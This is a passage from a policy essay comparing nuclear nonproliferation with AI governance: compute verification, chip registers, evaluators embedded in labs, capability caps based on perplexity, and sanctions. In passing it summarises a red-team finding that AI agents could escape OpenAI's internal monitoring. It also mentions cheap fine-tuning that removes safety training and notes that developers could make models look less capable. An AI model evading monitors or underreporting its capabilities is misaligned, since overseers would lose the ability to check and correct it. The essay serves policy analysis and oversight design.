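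Iran says it will let inspections resume when conditions allow, but not while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). It also worries about where the agency's information ends up, particularly since the United States offered up to $20 million for tips about Iran's nuclear programme. A state that expects an attack has reason to keep the location of its uranium secret whether or not it is building a bomb, so its refusal is hard to interpret, and an inspection agency has no way to resolve the ambiguity.

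### What inspectors could count in AI

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder. A chip is a discrete item, like a fuel assembly, so a count should match the register exactly, and one missing chip is a real discrepancy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes backing up the register with records of each change of owner, random audits and, later, security features built into the chips. Data-centre inspections would check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that their use matched the operator's reports.

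Operators could still use the usual methods of nuclear cheating, such as borrowing chips from another site for the day of the count or leaving empty servers in the racks. The smugglers that the US Justice Department caught in 2025 had falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going, as Gomes notes, so a register built from paperwork would have been wrong. The register would also miss chips that buyers received before it began, unless their owners came forward.

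A bigger difficulty is that a complete count of the chips shows where they are but not what they have done. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment and tell roughly what a plant did to it. But a chip overwrites its memory when it starts the next job, and a finished training run leaves no residue that inspectors could swab from a surface. To know what a chip was doing, they need a record made at the time.

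The simplest records are the operator's own logs. Al Ramiah and colleagues include reviews of these logs among their checks, much as a tax office audits accounts after the year ends. Logs are cheap to keep, but the operator writes them and could falsify them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a way to test whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends a calculation to a randomly chosen chip, which can answer on time only if it is free. Companies might accept this test because it reveals nothing about the content of the chip's work. But for the same reason, a late answer could mean either that the chip is working on an unreported training run or that it is serving customers. The test would therefore be much more useful in a data centre reported as idle than in one reported to be serving a popular chatbot.

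Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip periodically save a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer would keep a full record of every training run, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick some chips, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which run each fingerprint came from. Re-running a short stretch of the training would then show whether the explanation is true.

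Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a share *f* of the chips in the register and an inspector checks *s* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

Suppose the register lists a million chips and the run uses 43,000 of them, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on H100s. Then *f* is 0.043, and checking 69 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the run. If better algorithms reduced the same job to 43 chips, the inspector would need to check nearly 70,000 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore very efficient against large runs but nearly useless against small ones, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

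Both figures also assume that the chips are in the register and that the owner has not broken the part that saves the fingerprints. The owner has the chip for years and may have a government's engineers to help tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors also worry about tampering with their cameras, but they can replace a suspect camera, while a flaw in a chip's design stays in every copy already sold.

Reporting rules based on cluster size can also miss large runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that threshold, running at 30 per cent of its peak, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 40 days. A developer could also split a run between sites that are each below the threshold, though the run would be slower.

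### The step that inspectors would not see

The last stage of building a nuclear weapon is also hard to observe. Allison and Herzog explain that a small laboratory can assemble a weapon without the emissions or large buildings that reveal an enrichment plant. This gives inspectors another reason to concentrate on fissile material.

Removing a model's refusals is a similar small, private step. Gomes cites research in which further training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, broke a commercial model's safety training. But inspecting the earlier step, obtaining a model, does not help much, because an attacker can start from an open-weight model and needs no scarce material.

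Inspectors could do more about weights that a developer keeps private. They could check who has access to the files, whether the machines that hold them can connect to the internet, and whether the developer would notice a large transfer. These checks focus on security because a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Inspectors also have less time to catch the theft of an AI model than the diversion of uranium. The agency can set a one-month deadline for detecting missing highly enriched uranium because a state needs days or weeks to turn it into bomb parts and usually has other work on the weapon left to finish. A stolen model needs no such work, so an inspector who arrives after the theft is too late, however good the records. But a training run that takes three months leaves time to notice and object.

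### Whether the nuclear lessons carry over

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the main attempt to draw lessons for AI from nuclear verification. Baker studied the mechanics and politics of verification in three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with the right preparations, checking compliance with rules on AI development would be about as hard as problems that nuclear arms control has already managed.

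He attached two conditions. Somebody has to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments should also set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if they later decide to.

The first condition matters more for AI than it did for reactors. A nuclear inspector who sees a plant's accounts learns commercially sensitive information, but an inspector with full access to an AI developer's computers might be able to copy the model itself. Careless inspection could therefore spread the model it was supposed to contain. Iran's complaints about leaks from the IAEA suggest that fear of such a leak could quickly become a reason, or an excuse, to shut inspectors out.

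Nuclear history mostly supports the second condition. The agency began with modest powers and gained stronger ones after Iraq because there was already an institution to strengthen. But the Additional Protocol took six years to draft, a period in which AI changes a great deal, and many states took much longer to accept it.

Baker's conclusion covers only AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it applies better to an agreement between great powers about their largest projects than to an effort to stop criminal groups.

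*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Overlapping methods are sensible for the same reason that the IAEA does not rely on nuclear material accounts alone. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work with these approaches, but that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them.

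The approaches that rely on people look the most usable now. They need no new chips, and the exile group's exposure of Natanz shows how useful informants can be. A secret training project would need skilled staff, who tend to know one another and change jobs often. But a government that controls its researchers' movements could keep them quiet for longer than an American company could.

### Evaluators inside the companies

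In late 2026 two leading developers gave outsiders inside access without any treaty. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

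OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

There is some evidence that this kind of access uncovers problems. Before those agreements, researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways an agent could escape monitoring. It also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks for a score. An inspector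 who reviewed only the company's published policies would probably have missed this gap. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, though. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can fine it or close it. METR can do neither, but it can publish its findings, subject to redactions. The company can decline to renew the arrangement. The evaluators work only at companies that invited them, and they study how a company manages its own models, which is a different task from checking whether chips have gone missing or a rival has copied the weights.

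Iran's use of the Additional Protocol shows the risk of relying on voluntary access. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, resumed under a later nuclear deal, and stopped again in February 2021. The agency has not been able to rule out undeclared nuclear work in Iran since then, a problem that began more than four years before the country was bombed.

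## Why most states did not want the bomb, and whether AI allows a similar bargain

Inspectors and licensing officials could concentrate on a few countries because most governments were not trying to build a bomb. Of the 21 states that explored nuclear weapons but never acquired them, 14 gave up before starting a weapons programme. Asterisk attributes this restraint to several causes that reinforced each other. Promises of protection made a bomb less useful, the risk of sanctions or attack discouraged states from seeking one, and a norm against acquiring one may have mattered more than either.

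### Protection and pressure

The United States promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and a few others, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Allies that trusted this promise had less reason to build a bomb, and any that started building one risked losing American protection. After India's 1974 test, American officials repeated these guarantees in Europe and Asia on the understanding that the allies would go without weapons of their own. The Soviet Union held its Warsaw Pact allies to the same rule, though in the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania had secretly extracted plutonium.

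President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme when American protection of South Korea weakened. In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American troops in the country, whose capital lay within range of North Korean artillery. Park's officials arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have let them extract plutonium from reactor fuel.

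American officials worked out what Park was doing in late 1974 and early 1975. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 under pressure from the United States and from Canada, which was selling it a reactor. But Park kept the French contract, since the treaty allows reprocessing plants that are open to inspectors. That June he told American journalists that South Korea would have to build its own bomb if it lost American nuclear protection. The United States then threatened to hold up loans for a power reactor, and in December its ambassador warned that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea cancelled the plant the next month.

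The cancellation did not settle whether South Korea would seek a bomb, because President Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw the remaining American ground troops. Some weapons research seems to have continued until about 1978, the year Hymans gives for the end of the project. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. The United States also made Taiwan give up reprocessing in the 1970s, and had to intervene again in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist defected with evidence that the work had resumed.

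The timing in South Korea is good evidence that the guarantee mattered, but American leverage there was unusual because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, much of its credit and its reactors. Other cases fit this explanation less well. Britain and France built bombs while they were members of NATO, and Sweden and Switzerland had no guarantee and built none. Comparing protected with unprotected states probably makes guarantees look less effective than they were, because the United States mostly protected countries that faced a serious threat, which were the ones most likely to want a bomb.

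Security guarantees also have to be maintained. When Ukraine gave up its Soviet weapons in 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none of them promised to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In recent polls, about 70 per cent of South Koreans have said they want their country to have nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

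### The norm and the nuclear-free zones

The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons developed alongside a taboo against using them, as people learned what had happened in Hiroshima. Asterisk's essay argues that the weapons now have little military or political value for the vast majority of the treaty's 191 members.

Nobody can separate the norm's effect from a simple lack of need, because a government that thinks the bomb is useless won't build one either. The South Korean polls suggest that the norm is weakest where people feel threatened. It probably has the most effect in countries that had little need for a bomb anyway, where it makes asking for one embarrassing.

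Governments have written the norm into regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. The first was the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have signed, Cuba last in 1995. The South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia followed. Such treaties help when two neighbours would each prefer to go without the bomb but fear that the other is building one. By joining, they can reassure each other and avoid an arms race.

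Argentina and Brazil are the best example, though the nuclear-weapon-free zone set up by the Tlatelolco treaty deserves only part of the credit. In the 1980s both were enriching uranium outside IAEA inspection, and each watched the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' plants, and in 1994 both brought the treaty fully into force, 27 years after it was signed. Their return to civilian government in the 1980s probably did more to end the rivalry, and the treaty gave them a way to make the change official.

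A signature could also mean nothing. Libya signed the African treaty in 1996 and received its first centrifuges from Khan's network the next year.

### What the treaty offered in exchange

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. That promise, to "pursue negotiations in good faith", has no deadline.

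Civil technology cannot have been the main attraction for most members. Only 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes in 2017, so the right to build reactors was of little use to more than four in five members. The IAEA does also help poorer countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. Fuhrmann found that states that received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes, so the offer could also work against nonproliferation.

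The Nonproliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament has produced mixed results. The United States and Russia have cut their combined arsenals from 57,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War to fewer than 11,000. But the end of their rivalry explains those cuts better than the treaty, and New START, the last agreement limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Nearly every member benefited from its neighbours' restraint. A country that has no reactors and does not expect the nuclear powers to disarm still gains if the country next door opens its plants to inspectors. That may explain why so many governments accepted an unequal treaty, and why India, whose rival China already had the bomb, did not. The estimate that members were about six times less likely to pursue a bomb is for the treaty as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of neighbours' restraint from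 the effects of the treaty's other benefits.

### The bargain that failed in 1946

The first proposal for a nuclear bargain was much more ambitious than the NPT. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the United States, then the only country with the bomb, came to propose giving it up.

A group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer drafted the original version, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, in March 1946. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because they did not think inspection would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no state would be far behind.

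Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations in June, made it harsher. His version let private firms keep mining and refining, abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
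|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | Individual states, under two UN committees |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In phases, once the authority exists | Late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Protection against cheating | A balance of plants between countries | Punishment that no state can veto | Each state's own courts, with the veto kept |

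Who took the risk depended on the order of the steps. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources first, while the United States gave up little until later and could walk away in the meantime. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko's version put the risk on the United States, which would have had to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

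In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Neither side expected much by then. The American government had given up hope by the middle of the year and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

A fairer order might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure had more than enough causes, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, so its details are better evidence than its outcome.

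The NPT also fixed an advantage, that of the five states that already had the bomb, but it succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nothing at the start, and most of the states that did give something up had never decided to build a weapon. The Baruch Plan had asked for restraint in 1946 from the Soviet Union, the government that wanted a bomb most. An unequal bargain seems to work only when the states it puts at a disadvantage do not mind very much.

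### The treaty under strain in 2026

Members review the NPT about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus, so a single government can block it. Goodman notes that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected wording about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops had seized. The May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran.

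Iran's case strains the treaty because members can see either side as having broken the bargain. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what a power reactor needs, and inspectors could not say where the material was. But the United States, a member, and Israel, which never joined, had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran, as a member, has a right to civil nuclear technology. Whether a government wants the conference to condemn Iran or its attackers will depend on whether it stresses the enrichment or the bombing.

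Goodman concludes that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. By October, Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) had called the review process the best mechanism for dealing with problems such as nuclear build-ups, but said it was "becoming irrelevant". In late November, Khotcholava (2026) wrote in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, for the UN's disarmament research institute, that members remain divided over every part of the exchange, including disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The conference also failed to deal with the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

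A failed conference does limited practical damage. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so their obligations continue even if a conference agrees on no text. No member left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. If Iran withdrew, as members of its parliament debated doing in November, the damage would be much greater.

### Whether AI has a useful part to offer

The nuclear bargain worked because most governments would have gained little from a bomb and could have the useful part of the technology without it. The United States makes this exchange directly in agreements with nearly 50 countries, according to Klyman and Piliero. Each partner receives fuel for ordinary power reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium.

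AI Frontiers gives a good reason to think that a similar bargain over AI would require greater sacrifices. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can do without it. AI is useful in almost every trade, so a government that accepted limits on it would give up benefits in its hospitals, factories and armed forces. Companies had little say in early nuclear programmes, but AI companies would be giving up their main product.

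The value of AI also rises gradually as models improve. A nuclear state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe, like Klyman and Piliero, see no such plateau in AI. Two great powers that agreed on a limit would each have a standing reason to go slightly past it. For smaller countries, though, the gradual rise in value makes restraint easier. A country using a model a few months behind the frontier has most of the benefit of AI, whereas a country without the bomb has none of its strategic value. Asking a smaller country to go without only the newest models would therefore be a mild demand, at least until it believed that a rival had them.

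Klyman and Piliero also object that nothing inside a model separates its peaceful uses from its harmful ones. The same system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A nuclear supplier can sell reactor fuel without selling the enrichment plant, but a developer cannot sell a model's chemistry skills without including the dangerous ones.

A developer can, however, sell answers without handing over the model. Customers who send requests to the developer's servers get most of the benefit, and the developer can refuse some requests and investigate the people who make them. This is similar to supplying reactor fuel instead of centrifuges. As with the nuclear arrangement, the controls are imperfect, because users find jailbreaks and competitors train their own models on the answers.

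Dependence on a supplier is the harder problem. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in a French enrichment plant, but after its 1979 revolution it never received the fuel. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A government that relies on American or Chinese servers for its hospitals and tax office has the same reason to worry about being cut off, but it has an easier alternative than Iran had because it can download an open-weight model. To persuade such a government, supervised access would have to be better than a free, unsupervised model.

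An offer of this kind would not satisfy a ransomware gang, because the gang wants the harmful capability itself. An AI bargain would have to be made with the governments and companies that could supply such groups, just as the nuclear bargain kept fissile material from terrorists by binding the states that held it.

### A line that people had to draw

The arithmetic of enrichment supports Röhrlich's reply that states had to negotiate the nuclear line too. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, the level in much reactor fuel, has 21. At 20 per cent there are four, and at 90 per cent there is only about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Most of the effort of enrichment goes into removing the first hundred or so of the 140 uranium-238 atoms.

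| Enrichment level | Share of the work needed to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | About three-quarters |
| 20% (where "highly enriched" begins) | About nine-tenths |
| 60% (Iran's highest declared level) | About 98 per cent |

These shares come from the standard formula for enrichment work and vary slightly with how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. Governments chose the 20 per cent line, but nothing changes abruptly there, and the 2015 deal with Iran set a limit of 3.67 per cent. Reprocessing has no obvious line between peaceful and military use either. Japan built its plant at Rokkasho to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, although Klyman and Piliero say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose.

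In 1946, experts proposed letting countries run power reactors on "denatured" material, which they believed could not be used in a bomb, but it was not technically possible to make such material.

Röhrlich also disputes the common story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved believed they could not prevent it, and it took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority. When Eisenhower proposed the IAEA, he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw public attention away from its military side. The absence of a comparable AI disaster is therefore a weaker argument against early rules than it sounds, although Asterisk is probably right that the taboo against using nuclear weapons depended on evidence of their effects.

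Her reply answers the claim that AI cannot have a line, but it does not propose one. Nuclear negotiators could base a line on uranium's enrichment level. Instruments could measure it, the danger rose with it, and few civil users needed more than 5 per cent. A line for AI would first need a comparable measure. The first candidate was the number of computing operations, but that line keeps moving because better algorithms can achieve the same results with fewer operations.

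### Proposed bargains for AI

Most proposals for an AI bargain borrow from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, which offered civil technology in exchange for oversight. The best known is "Chips for Peace", which the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and other inputs to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

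"Chips for Peace" gives poorer countries a reason to cooperate, which plain export controls do not. Its weak point is China, which would face the controls as a non-member. China can make some chips of its own, and its companies already give strong models away. Gheorghe's history of the nuclear market suggests that a country that disliked the proposal's conditions could turn to Chinese suppliers, much as India played one nuclear supplier off against another.

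*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz co-wrote, raises other difficulties. Nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe, so members could not show that they had kept their side of the bargain. Competition also makes it hard for a leading country to promise credibly that it will use its lead to work on safety. Restricting chips could provoke the arms race it is meant to prevent.

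Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" instead of controls on hardware. Developers could keep building unless tests found that a model had reached a dangerous ability agreed in advance, and would then have to stop or add protections. This limits the dangerous ability directly, while the enrichment limit does so only indirectly. But someone has to run the tests, and tests can miss an ability that users later find. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot add protections once that happens.

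Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager use the name "NPT+" for a regime that combines nonproliferation with norms about how those who have the technology may use it. As an alternative, they consider an international monopoly, which is close to what the experts proposed in 1946. NPT+ requires less of governments, because a state can accept a rule on use without giving up the capability. It still relies on nonproliferation to protect against misuse, because criminals do not follow norms of use.

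Klyman and Piliero describe a smaller exchange that might be easier to start with. In the Cold War, they write, the Americans shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Each side was safer if the other's weapons had them. They think the United States and China, which together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, could share AI safety technology for the same reason. This would help against accidents and theft but would not affect models that companies publish deliberately.

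### Limits on capability

By September 2026 some people building frontier models were asking for outside restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose a bargain among developers.

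OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to one that did not. The NPT settled the first two questions from the start by banning any nuclear explosive and having the IAEA check compliance.

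Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss that Jakub Pachocki had proposed as a basis for limits. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores the week before.

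A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on operations, because a developer that finds a more efficient method gets a better score and so comes closer to the limit. But perplexity doesn't reflect the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If developers had adopted GPT-4's score as their limit in 2023, OpenAI could have made nearly all of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking it. Mowshowitz adds that differences in training data and in how text is cut into pieces make scores hard to compare between companies.

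Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on a general index of ability from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. The uncertainty range for that percentage is 35 to 75 per cent.

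On those figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because the models in the sample came from companies free to improve both stages of training, while companies under a cap would put all their effort into the stage it does not cover. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models. He still thinks halving the speed would be better than doing nothing.

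Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own scores and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete scheme would need to make up for them. Ivanov mentions another possible weakness, that developers could make their models look less capable than they are. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

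The way this exchange began is more promising than the measure. OpenAI published sensitive figures about itself before asking anyone else to, and Anthropic published its own less than two weeks later, whereas Baruch asked the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs. A common limit would also shrink the leader's advantage instead of preserving it, as the Baruch Plan would have done, because the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait while the others caught up. Followers should like that more than the Soviet Union liked Baruch's terms, and the leaders' shareholders should like it less.

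A cap on how capable models may become would let other developers catch up with the leaders, which is also its drawback as a way to deny access. The cap does not control who gets the models below it. While the leaders waited, the companies that publish their models' weights would approach the cap too, and an attacker could then download a model nearly as capable as the best one anybody was allowed to build. A cap would keep a dangerous ability from attackers only if developers set it below the level at which that ability appears, and they would have to know that level before anyone had built a model that reached it.

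## Enforcement: sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

An agreed limit, whether on enriched uranium or on an AI model's capabilities, restrains a determined violator only if others are ready to enforce it. Because the IAEA cannot punish violations, governments have done so themselves, with trade sanctions, sabotage and air strikes. They have to act before the weapon exists, because afterwards the violator can threaten them with it.

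### How much time governments have

Breakout time is the interval between a government's decision to cheat and the day it has enough fissile material for one bomb. Finishing the weapon takes longer. Analysts measure to the material because an enrichment plant is usually large enough to find and bomb, unlike the workshops where engineers would assemble the weapon. Enforcement has a chance only when

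time to notice + time to agree on a response + time to carry it out < breakout time

A state's stock of enriched uranium matters as much as its number of centrifuges, because most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages. A plant that would take a year to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium would need much less time if it started with a large enough stock of partly enriched uranium.

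| Starting stock | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 12 months |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 3 months |
| 20% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1 week |

Inspectors who visit every month would detect a breakout from natural uranium early enough to give governments half a year to debate a response, but they could entirely miss a breakout from uranium enriched to 60 per cent if it took place between visits.

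The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was partly meant to lengthen this interval. American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in two or three months, and they designed the limits on its centrifuges and uranium stock to extend that time to a year. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran later built up its stock again.

Breakout time covers only the plants that outsiders know about. A government could instead enrich uranium at a secret site, which analysts call a sneak-out. Most of the states that cheated under the NPT preferred to work in secret.

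### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Sanctions have a poor record against states already trying to build a bomb. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that this record is misleading, because the threat of sanctions works mostly by deterring governments from starting a weapons program.

Suppose ten governments want a nuclear bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade or protection, and they drop the idea because they believe the United States would cut them off. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and don't stop when the United States sanctions them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would suggest that sanctions always fail, although the threat of sanctions stopped eight of the ten governments.

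Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law and the United States began to impose them regularly on proliferators. From then on, he finds, only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued the bomb. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

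The eight states in the example would leave the same record if they had never wanted a bomb. Miller therefore tests whether dependence on the United States predicts restraint, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, and studies South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Dependence is a useful test because the NPT and the suppliers' rules, which arrived at about the same time, did not apply only to America's partners. It is imperfect, though, because the countries that relied most on American protection also had less need for a weapon of their own. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence, since both had already started programmes when they gave way to American pressure.

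Brazil fits less well, because it traded heavily with the United States and Hymans dates the start of its project to 1978. In Pakistan's case, the threat was not credible. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Americans needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Aid resumed in the early 1980s. When the United States cut it off again in 1990, Pakistan could already build a bomb.

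### North Korea

Sanctions gave the United States little leverage over North Korea, and a war would have put North Korea's neighbours at great risk. After North Korea first announced that it was leaving the NPT, in March 1993, American officials considered bombing its reactor complex at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul within minutes. The two governments instead made a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and in return the United States and its allies promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.

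The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of that notice in 1993. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching since the freeze began.

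Other governments saw all this happen and had more than three years to respond. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq in early 2003, and China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, feared its collapse. The UN Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Council tightened them repeatedly as North Korea carried out five more tests, the last in 2017.

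North Korea's failure to respond to sanctions is roughly what Miller's theory would predict of an isolated regime. Its technical success is harder to explain, and a reviewer of Miller's later book for the scholarly forum ISSF notes that Miller and Vipin Narang have written about why most theories of international relations missed it. The case is discouraging for enforcement because the programme was detected with enough time to act, but the governments with the most influence over North Korea were unwilling to use it. The 1994 bargain delayed the plutonium programme for longer than any of the sanctions did.

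### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq and that was close to starting up. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the reactor was under inspection.

Supporters of the raid say it denied Saddam Hussein a plutonium route to the bomb. Critics argue that the reactor was badly suited to making weapons plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off its fuel if inspectors had caught Iraq trying. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack started a secret weapons programme, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Hymans dates the start of Iraq's project to 1982, after the raid, which is consistent with the first of these findings.

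The new programme was much bigger than what the raid destroyed. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money at Tuwaitha, the site of the reactor. The essay uses political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. Only Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war ended the programme.

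Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have worked without the raid. Its program might have lacked direction for years, or it might have learned enough from the French reactor to build a better one in secret. But the sharp rise in Iraq's effort after the raid is well documented, and it is the best evidence that bombing can change a government's aims as well as its capabilities.

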